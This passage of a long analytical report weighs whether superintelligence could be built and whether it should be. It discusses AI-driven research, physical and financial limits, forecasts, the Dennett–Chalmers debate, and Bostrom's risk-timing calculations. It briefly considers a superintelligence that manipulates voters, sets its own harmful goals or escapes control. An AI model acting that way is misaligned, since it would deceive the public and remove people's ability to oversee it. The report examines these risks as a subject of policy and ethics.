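AI now does much of the work in the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

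AI agents have also carried out whole research projects. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of them an AI safety problem, which was to find out whether a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

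These results are strong evidence against the view that machines cannot contribute to their own improvement. However, both projects had a clear measure of success. In the April project, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, although it argues that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which Claude does well.

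AI can increase the amount of code written without increasing progress proportionally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Thorstad's bottlenecks would predict this, since someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. AI companies may be less affected, because they can use an improvement in their own research without finding customers for it.

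The most direct evidence of an explosion would be accelerating progress in AI. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But companies were also buying far more chips, so self-improvement may explain only part of the change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues that gains over a few generations do not show that the acceleration will last. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but are probably approaching it.

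### Power, chips and money

The physical constraints Thorstad describes are already affecting the industry. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are limiting growth, and that developers will not build all the data centers they have planned.

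Finance is another constraint. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. If AI does not earn the profits that lenders expect, the money for the next generation of data centers could disappear. That would be one of Chalmers's situational defeaters, though perhaps only temporarily, since railways and the internet both kept expanding after their investors suffered heavy losses.

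The computer scientist Tim Dettmers made a more fundamental argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He wrote that discussions of AGI and superintelligence treat computation as abstract, when it is physical. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more resources, and the chips that train AI stopped getting much better for their cost around 2018. Later gains came from tricks that work only a few times, such as less precise arithmetic. Halving the length of each number twice, for example, takes it from 16 binary digits to four, and halving it twice more would leave only one. Dettmers thought that scaling might have only a year or two left and that self-improving AI would face the same diminishing returns.

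Dan Fu, another computer scientist, replied the same month that developers were using only a fraction of their chips' computing power. He added that the models then available had been trained on older and smaller clusters, so they did not yet show the effects of newer hardware. Progress during 2026, including the AI proofs in mathematics, favors Fu in the short run. It does not refute the longer-term argument, since Dettmers's two years have not passed and more efficient use of chips also has a limit. But Dettmers's AGI has to do physical as well as mental work, so he could be right about AGI in that sense and wrong about a superintelligence that only thinks.

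A software-driven explosion would also need few new chips at first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI becomes as good as expert researchers and costs no more to run than it does now. If so, a shortage of power would limit experiments long before it limited the number of researchers.

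### Forecasts

Early forecasts of an intelligence explosion were often far too optimistic. Chalmers reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading advocate of caution about AI, predicted in 1996 that it would happen by 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Informed people still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He considered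 an intelligence explosion caused by self-improvement credible but unlikely.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would reach a more demanding milestone, outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

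*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching the human level.

These forecasts are more compatible than their dates make them seem, and none of them is a forecast of superintelligence. By 2028, a system might be able to do what most people can do, as Legg expects, and still not outperform the best tenth of lawyers, engineers and accountants until 2050. Even then, it might not greatly exceed the very best of them.

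## Dennett and Chalmers: possible, but worth building?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually assume that people will keep trying to build it, but Daniel Dennett doubted that they had good reason to. He and Chalmers discussed superintelligence in Brooklyn in March 2019, in the conversation that Brockman moderated and published. Chalmers said that superintelligence is possible and briefly repeated his 2010 case for self-improving machines. Dennett disputed almost none of this, but he complained that philosophers spend too much time on what is possible in principle, when many possible things will never exist.

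His example was a bridge across the Atlantic. He said people could build one but will not do it in a hundred years or even a thousand, because it would cost too much and be "a foolish endeavor". He thought many imagined AI projects were like this, and that some would cause more problems than they solved. In this report's terms, he was calling some of these projects impractical and others undesirable, but none impossible.

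### The gall bladder and the bird

Dennett had argued this way for 25 years. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett 1994), he predicted that nobody would ever make a robot that is conscious in just the way people are. He wrote that the reason might be deep, if conscious robots are impossible in principle, or trivial, if they cost too much. He compared them to a gall bladder, which is only a collection of atoms, but which nobody will ever make by putting atoms together. In another version of the paper, *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett 1994), he gave "mundane, economic reasons" for his doubts. He added that a conscious robot would not break any law of nature, unlike a perpetual motion machine, to which Landgrebe and Smith later compared AGI.

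Both versions also discuss Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List*. Each frame is a grid of gray dots, so animators could in principle have made the film on computers, but it was far easier to film actors. Dennett suspected that designing an adult mind by hand would be similarly impractical, and that the only realistic method might be to build a robot infant and let it learn. He was then helping a team at MIT develop Cog, a humanoid robot that would learn this way. The team did not expect to create a conscious agent, but they hoped to learn which problems were hard by building a real robot.

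In a 2009 interview with Big Think, Dennett imagined a robotic bird that weighs three or four ounces, flies around a room, catches flies and lands on a twig. He thought it was possible in principle but would cost much more than sending people to the Moon. Engineers would learn little from it, because they could study flight and navigation separately without building the whole bird. There are already plenty of birds, and for practical purposes people can make "quasi birds", such as tiny surveillance drones, that do not copy real birds perfectly.

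### Which reasons apply to superintelligence?

Dennett's examples give three reasons not to build something: it costs too much, it teaches us little, or we already have plenty like it. His fourth reason, which he developed most fully in 2019, is that it would do harm. He was usually talking about conscious agents, so the table shows how far each reason applies to a superintelligence without consciousness.

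| Reason | Dennett's example | Does it apply to a superintelligence that is not conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A bridge across the Atlantic | Yes, if it would cost more than it is worth |
| Little to learn | The robotic bird | Hardly, since people would want it for the work it could do |
| Plentiful supply | Birds and people | No, since nobody alive is superintelligent |
| Harm | Agents that nobody can punish or control | Yes, if it can act on its own |

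Dennett wrote in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019) that the world has more than enough natural conscious agents for any task that needs one. He also expected consciousness to make a robot more anxious but no more intelligent, according to Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* If he was right, a company trying to build a superintelligence could leave consciousness out, and much of his case against conscious agents would not apply to that system.

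Dennett said less about superintelligence itself. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he compared the story of AI overtaking its creators to an urban legend, plausible enough to spread and with an enjoyably frightening ending. According to Afflictor's *He Argues Humans Have Always Been Largely Robotic*, he accepted that superintelligence is logically possible but called it a "pernicious fantasy" that distracts people from more pressing problems. Even if it does distract them, that is only a reason to talk about it less, not evidence that nobody will build it.

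### Will anyone make a conscious computer?

Many specialists disagree with Dennett even about conscious machines. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants were told to consider only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73% chance that one will ever be created, a 20% chance that one will be created by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050.

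The averages were 86.4% for "possible" and 70.7% for "ever created". Since only possible things can be created, the difference of about 16 percentage points is the average chance participants gave to Dennett's position, that digital minds are possible but nobody will ever make one. These figures don't forecast superintelligence, because a digital mind might be no smarter than an ordinary person, and a superintelligence might feel nothing. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

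Some participants expected a demand for digital minds, for example as companions. Others thought consciousness might appear as a byproduct of making AI more intelligent. This is a problem for Dennett's point about supply, because people often produce things nobody wants, such as smog. If consciousness comes with some kinds of intelligence, companies could create conscious beings by accident even though there are already plenty of conscious people.

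### Tools and colleagues

Dennett proposed building "smart tools" instead of "artificial colleagues". He said in Brockman's transcript that a colleague is someone who can be a coauthor and take moral responsibility for decisions. He thought AI at the time was nowhere near that, and that people should not try to bring it closer.

Dennett explained the problem with a challenge he once gave his students at Tufts University, to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The robot would have to understand the clauses and also have something to lose if it broke its promise. Locking up an AI would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. He concluded that such robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

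Contracts with machines might still work. Courts cannot imprison a company either, but they can take its money, which makes its contracts binding. Similarly, if an AI owned property and needed it to achieve its goals, the risk of losing it might give the AI a reason to keep its promises, although this would not make the AI morally responsible in Dennett's sense.

Dennett also thought tools would cause trouble long before anyone built a superintelligence. One danger is that people lose skills. Drivers who rely on GPS forget how to read maps, and hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand. Something that starts as an option can become a necessity, and he compared this to the ancestors of today's primates, which ate so much fruit that they lost the ability to make their own vitamin C.

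A commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) replies that people have always depended on technology. The writer still finds Dennett's fear realistic, because if the electricity grid failed, we would be back in the 19th century without the knowledge people then needed to live.

The other danger is misplaced trust. In 2015 Dennett described the real threat as "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". People are easily fooled about what a machine understands. One of his teaching assistants screamed "It's alive!" when she shook hands with the robot Cog, although the arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to the robot. He objected to the "Disneyfication" of AI, his term for giving programs cute human touches, and thought people should condemn it as false advertising. He also wanted operators of powerful AI systems to need a license, as pharmacists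 do. Applicants would have to find a system's weaknesses before they could use it.

But his own examples show how hard it is to keep a tool from making decisions. Dennett wrote that if a program diagnosed illnesses more reliably than any doctor, using it would be a moral obligation, and a doctor who overruled it would be asking for a malpractice suit. The program would officially only advise, but if no sensible doctor dared to reject its advice, it would in effect be making the decision.

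### Chalmers on incentives

Chalmers called Dennett's plan "a beautiful vision" but doubted it was realistic. He used Dennett's own example of navigation software, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Tesla's cars had worked this way until the company added a "navigate on autopilot" button. When a driver pressed it, the car followed the route itself, steering and changing freeways, although in 2019 it could not do this on city streets.

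Chalmers expected the same to happen wherever speed is valuable. An army might begin with software that only helps soldiers identify targets, but in a serious war, waiting for human approval would put it at a disadvantage against an army whose weapons did not need approval. He thought finance and science would create similar pressure. He used "autonomous" to mean only that a system has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, which he did not think required consciousness or free will.

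Dennett answered that nobody wants cars to be that autonomous. Developers who wanted an AI with its own goals could write the goals and rules by hand, which he thought would be very hard and easy to get wrong, or they could let the system learn and evolve, but then they would not control how autonomous it became. Dennett said that if Chalmers was right that market pressures would make such systems inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed."

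That reply is only that the outcome would be bad. This does not contradict Chalmers's prediction, since people may bring the outcome about anyway. Each company or army can have a good reason to take people out of the loop, even when everyone would be better off if none of them did. Chalmers did not recommend this outcome either. He thought it would give developers an enormous responsibility to choose the right goals.

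The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question asking Dennett whether there was a middle ground between conscious entities and tools, since a program could pursue goals in the real world with unlimited skill, as AlphaGo does on a Go board, and still not be conscious. Dennett agreed that a very intelligent system need not be conscious in any interesting way. He thought human consciousness depends on being able to examine one's own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. A system could, in his view, test hypotheses and analyze causes without this ability.

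Dennett's answer allows for a superintelligence that is more than a passive tool but is not conscious. It could not resent being used, and conscious people could not take its place. It would still raise the control problems that worried him.

In a comment on the debate, quoted in part on Deric Bownds's *MindBlog* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark divides possible AI minds into two categories. "Passive" AIs learn from large sets of data to do what people have specified, such as winning at Go. "Active" AIs start with only a very broad imperative and form their own goals by acting in the world. Clark thinks only active AIs could be conscious in a way people would recognize. He would worry about them most, but he would also "greatly like" to see them, because they would be real explorations of the space of possible minds. Dennett's reasons leave out this curiosity, which has often been people's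 main reason for spending a great deal of money on things such as telescopes.

### Is superintelligence like a bridge?

An Atlantic bridge is clearly not worth building. Its purpose is known, and engineers can roughly estimate its cost. The sea crossing between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau is about 55 kilometers long and cost about $19 billion. Ireland is about 3,000 kilometers from Newfoundland, so at the same price per kilometer the bridge would cost about $1 trillion. The actual cost would be far higher, because much of the Atlantic is more than three kilometers deep. Driving across at 100 kilometers an hour would take 30 hours, whereas a plane takes about five.

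Nobody can do this calculation for superintelligence, because its cost is unknown and no existing alternative does the same job, whereas planes already do the bridge's. Superintelligence might be worth far more than any bridge, or it might be a disaster. This uncertainty means we cannot dismiss the project as an obvious waste of money, though it is not a reason to build it.

The other difference is that half a bridge is useless, while a half-finished AI project may already have products to sell. Suppose a project has ten stages, each costing $10 billion, and the finished product is worth $80 billion. A developer who has to pay for everything in advance will lose $20 billion. But if each stage also produces something that sells for $9 billion, the net cost falls to $10 billion, and the developer can stop at any point. A project that nobody would pay for as a whole may therefore go ahead one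 stage at a time, even if nobody decided at the start to finish it.

This is roughly how companies have developed AI. In 1994 Dennett asked who would pay for a machine as complex as a person. As they built data centers for AI, the largest cloud companies were on track to raise roughly as much from bonds in 2026 as the entire Apollo program cost in today's money.

But revenue from customers does not yet cover the cost of the next stage. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash that year than it took in, and was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. If investors stop providing money, cost may still stop a project that has useful products.

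Dennett's other two analogies concern copying. It would be absurd to assemble a gall bladder from atoms, but a replacement organ does not have to match the original atom for atom. Dennett pointed out in the same 1994 paper that artificial heart valves work very well, although they are far simpler than natural ones. He used this to argue against the idea that a conscious robot would need all the complexity of a human body.

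The robotic bird example has a similar weakness. *Stanford Engineers Create Perching Bird-like Robot* (Stanford University, 2021) describes a drone with birdlike legs that can land on branches, which was part of Dennett's specification. It cost far less than a Moon landing. This supports his view that quasi-birds are good enough for most purposes, but a superintelligence could also be the equivalent of a quasi-bird, since it does not have to resemble a person.

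### The 2019 predictions in December 2026

In 2019, Dennett's benchmark was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He thought Watson was "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent conscious AI. He said that making it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work and that nobody knew how to do it. In his essay from the same year, he compared the task to turning a pocket calculator into Watson.

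Nobody can check the percentage, because there is no unit for measuring progress toward a conscious AI. The estimate of the work may well have been right, but that much work is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a thousand engineers do ten person-centuries of work every year. Developers also did not have to start from Watson. They trained general models on vast amounts of text and then taught them to use computers. This is closer to Dennett's suggestion of letting a machine learn than to building a mind by hand, although the models needed neither a robot body nor a childhood.

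By December 2026, anyone could get an agent for $20 a month. OpenAI's "dots" can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They previously required a $100 subscription because they need so much computing power, but Forlini reports that OpenAI was able to lower the price after making its models more efficient. By OpenAI's own measure, its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot that monitors a user's internet bill and looks for a better deal if the price goes up. Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

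These agents are far from superintelligent, but they are autonomous in Chalmers's modest sense, at least to a limited degree. They undermine Dennett's claim that turning AI into agents was far off. His claim about consciousness is harder to judge, because a dot's ability to run errands is no evidence that it feels anything.

In March 2019, Chalmers predicted that AI would not reach general human intelligence within 20 years. He thought it might happen this century, but did not expect a superintelligence as far beyond people as people are beyond mice within 50 years. His prediction about human-level AI now looks less safe. In 2019 he described AI's successes in games, image recognition and speech recognition as amazing but limited. By 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Shane Legg expected minimal AGI before 2028. The agents on sale still make mistakes that a competent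 human assistant would avoid, but Chalmers's prediction has more than 12 years left to run.

His prediction about incentives has held up well for self-driving cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis on city streets, which Tesla's system could not handle in 2019. In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By September it offered driverless rides in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

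But commercial incentives do not make autonomy inevitable where a regulator can overrule a company. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily stopped using freeways across the United States in November after a ban in California. Chalmers's military example is harder, because no regulator has comparable power over rival states.

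Cost has weakened the most of Dennett's four reasons. AI is still extremely expensive, but many people are willing to pay for it before it is finished. The claim that building such machines would teach people little also looks weaker, now that AI systems have settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations. That there are already plenty of conscious people is still a good reason not to make conscious machines on purpose, though it was never a reason against superintelligence.

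His warnings about harm still apply. In 2019 he expected scientists to rely increasingly on "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody understands, and to get results that no single person understands. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits that description, although computers can check every step. He also complained about the kind of marketing now used for dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* illustrates them as colorful, fuzzy characters and describes them as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

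Dennett, who died in 2024, would probably have welcomed the way a dot leaves the decision to its user. In OpenAI's example, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. But a user who has approved a hundred sensible requests may stop reading them carefully. OpenAI also says that dots can "take on ongoing responsibilities". They can take on tasks, but only the user or a company can be held responsible if a dot makes an expensive mistake.

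## Whether the benefits would justify the risks

Cost was one of Dennett's reasons for doubt, but even if people can afford a project, they may have good reason not to pursue it if it could kill them. Whether superintelligence is worth that risk depends on its benefits, which its supporters expect to be large. In 2024, Sam Altman wrote of fixing the climate and discovering all of physics. That same year, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the world should commit fully to data centers because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway".

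The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha concludes that we lack good reason to think a superintelligence able to solve our major problems is near enough to justify large risks now. Her chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), appears in the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (Fay, Hoffmann and Flöther 2025).

### De Villiers-Botha's doubts

Some enthusiasts seem to imagine a machine with the greatest possible intelligence of every kind, which could perhaps solve any solvable problem. De Villiers-Botha accepts that this is logically possible but gives three reasons why it would not help us much. Nobody knows whether current methods can produce even AGI. It is even less clear how to get from today's systems to a maximally intelligent one. And such a system would need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change might come too late.

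The third reason is odd, since knowing when to stop thinking is part of intelligence. In any case, a superintelligence does not have to be maximally intelligent. The usual definition is closer to what de Villiers-Botha calls "human+" superintelligence. She thinks this kind is more likely and might help, but she notes that few people explain how greater wisdom or creativity would end poverty. She also worries that developers, who would have to limit the system to make it feasible, might accidentally leave out an ability it needed. Following Dennett, she argues that a system able to find solutions people have missed would need the freedom to set its own goals, some of which might be bad for us.

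She is more favorable to AGI. It would also be expensive and hard to build, but we already know what human-level work is worth. A machine that matched people at most tasks could take over dangerous and tedious work, so she thinks some risk in developing it may be justified. This distinction is reasonable but less sharp than it looks, because thousands of copies of an AGI that did medical research as well as a good scientist might provide much of what people hope for from superintelligence, and might be just as hard to control.

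Her conclusion goes further than her argument. She writes that without extraordinary evidence, we have to assume that failure is much more likely than success. But we can't infer that something will fail just because we lack evidence that it will work. Even a gamble with poor odds can be worth taking; a dying patient, for example, may sensibly try a drug that works one time in ten.

De Villiers-Botha also warns that merely trying to build a superintelligence could lead to human extinction by worsening climate change. This seems exaggerated. Even if gas plants supplied all the extra electricity that the International Energy Agency expects data centers to use by 2030, they would emit about 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.5% of what the world now emits from fossil fuels and industry. The main danger is what a superintelligence might do once it exists.

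### Is intelligence what is missing?

De Villiers-Botha's best point is that problems such as climate change are hard partly because they require coordination. Many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests, and a solution also has to be morally acceptable, affordable and quick. Some problems persist even though people already know a remedy, so a cleverer machine would not have to discover one. For decades, economists have recommended taxing carbon emissions, but voters dislike expensive fuel. Measles still killed about 100,000 people in 2023, although doctors have had a vaccine since 1963.

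Other problems, such as Alzheimer's disease, persist because nobody knows how to solve them. Inventions can also make a political problem easier by reducing the sacrifice it requires. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and many countries now install them because they are cheap. So intelligence could help with climate change even if the main obstacle is political, though perhaps not enough.

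A superintelligence would also be better than people at persuasion and political judgment. It might find a treaty that benefits every country, if one exists. But it might also get its way by manipulating voters, and few people would accept that as a solution.

De Villiers-Botha saw no good reason to assume that a system fluent in language would also become capable of scientific creativity. The AI proofs of 2026 count against this doubt because they relied on language models. But they are weak evidence about whether AI could solve social problems. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a climate treaty is fair. Some of the countries that have to sign the treaty would also lose by it, whereas nobody loses money if a proof is correct.

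Medicine is somewhere in between. Its questions have right answers, but finding them takes experiments and trials. The strongest recent case for building superintelligence depends mostly on medicine.

### Bostrom's case for building

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette forget that everyone is already dying. About 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a better comparison is surgery that might kill the patient, for a disease that will be fatal without it.

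Bostrom's calculations take a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the simplest version, someone either launches superintelligence now or never does, and the launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such 20-year-olds die each year, and if that rate stayed constant, people would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average.

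Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Expected remaining life is then

0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years with superintelligence, and 40 years without it.

If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the higher expectation when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or whenever *p* is below about 97%.

This makes almost any risk look acceptable, but "now or never" is an artificial choice. Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, say 10%. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it to 45%. About 2.5% of people die in that year, but half of them would have died in an immediate launch anyway, so waiting costs about 1.25 percentage points and gains five. If the risk starts at 20%, a year's wait gains two points and also costs about two, so there is little reason to delay. The best waiting time is

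*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today, *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 is the present death rate, and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 is the death rate after a success. The risk falls at the continuous rate *r*, which is about 0.105 for a 10% yearly reduction. The formula gives a delay of 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50% and eight months for 20%. Below a starting risk of about 19%, the result is negative, which means there should be no delay before launch.

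Bostrom's more detailed models assume a burst of safety progress once AGI exists and researchers can study it. The best strategy in these models is usually to move quickly to AGI and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

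### How the answer depends on the assumptions

The table shows the highest risk, calculated from Bostrom's equations, at which launching immediately is still the best choice. The first five rows compare an immediate launch with never launching, and the last two compare it with waiting.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% |
| The same, but the treatments arrive 20 years after the launch | 95% |
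| The same as the first row, but people discount the future by 3% a year | 44% |
| Life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60 | 33% |
| There is a 1% chance of 1,400 years, and otherwise 40 | 25% |
| A success brings 1,400 years, and waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year | 19% |
| A success brings 60 years, and waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year | 6% |

Slow clinical trials barely change the model's result, but discounting future years changes it a lot. At 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as this one. The 40 years people expect without superintelligence are then worth 18.2 of today's years, and the 1,400 years they expect if the launch succeeds are worth only 32.6. If the risk is 50%, launching is worth half of 32.6, or 16.3. That is less than 18.2, so in the model it is best never to launch. Without discounting, launching at the same risk would give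 an expected 700 years, compared with 40.

Many philosophers object to discounting years of life just because they come later. Also, if life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the acceptable risk with discounting would rise from 44% to 72%, which could reverse the answer again.

The fifth row shows how de Villiers-Botha's doubts bear on Bostrom's argument. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that does not kill us will be able to rejuvenate us. Suppose instead that it might be useless. With a 20% risk of extinction and no discounting, a 0.7% chance of rejuvenation is enough to make launching the better bet, so her doubts would have to be extremely strong to change the result. But most people would probably reject a gamble with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone and less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a great reward. The calculation favors launching only because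 1,400 years is such a large number. With 3% discounting, the chance of rejuvenation would have to be at least 32%.

Bostrom allows for diminishing returns from extra years of life, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Adding a modest degree of caution, based on health economics research, to his simplest model lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. People who think that 70 or 80 good years make a full life would be far more cautious. He replies that old people value further life more than others assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

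The short pauses Bostrom recommends also depend on his assumption about when safety progress slows down. He assumes that it slows after 0.3 years and again a year later, and in most of his scenarios the best pause is often exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, he recommends 1.3 years. If the second slowdown came five years after the first instead of one, the same equations would give a pause of more than four years.

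Nobody can measure the risk accurately either. The safety tests in Bostrom's model usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, yet in the sixth row of the table, launching is better at 10% and waiting is better at 20%.

### Whose lives count

Even among people alive today, interests differ. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each person's life. It would raise an 80-year-old's expected remaining life from eight years to 19.6 (0.7 × 28), but lower a 20-year-old's from 60 years to 56 (0.7 × 80). Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

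Leaving out future people makes a much larger difference. If 170,000 people die today, their children and grandchildren live on, but extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this omission striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what living people want. Many care about humanity's future, and Häggström suspects the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

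In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics, but that it is worth working out what follows from one part of a more complicated view. Another reader defended his focus on existing people, noting that people spend far more on their living relatives than on distant descendants. That is true, but people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

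A small change to Bostrom's formula can greatly lengthen the best wait before launching a superintelligence. Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving, and other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 0.001 and *m*<sub>1</sub> is zero. When the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 0.9%.

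At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. The wait will seem appalling to someone who counts only existing people, but justified to someone who gives great weight to future generations.

Slower safety progress raises the acceptable risk. If the risk fell by 3% a year, humanity should launch when the risk reached about 3%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) likewise found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

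### Who may take the risk

A patient can decide whether to accept the risks of surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risks on everyone. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström admits that giving every person on Earth a veto would amount to a ban, and that the same rule would have stopped most technological progress. He therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, and in his later essay for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

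Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we risk other people's lives whenever we drive to work or talk to someone while carrying the flu, so imposing a risk cannot be wrong in itself. He is right, but drivers impose tiny risks on one another, under laws that voters can change. An AI company would impose a far larger risk, mostly on people who have no say in its decisions.

Small risks also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%.

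Waiting also affects people who have not agreed to it. An 80-year-old who would take the gamble may die because others voted to delay. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, which would favor waiting. Bostrom's calculation treats the two alike because it counts only people's expected years of life.

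## Proposals to ban or limit superintelligence

Häggström wants most of the world's people to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, which would require a way to stop developers until then. Scientists, politicians and even AI companies have proposed limits on superintelligence, mostly because they think someone might succeed in building it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

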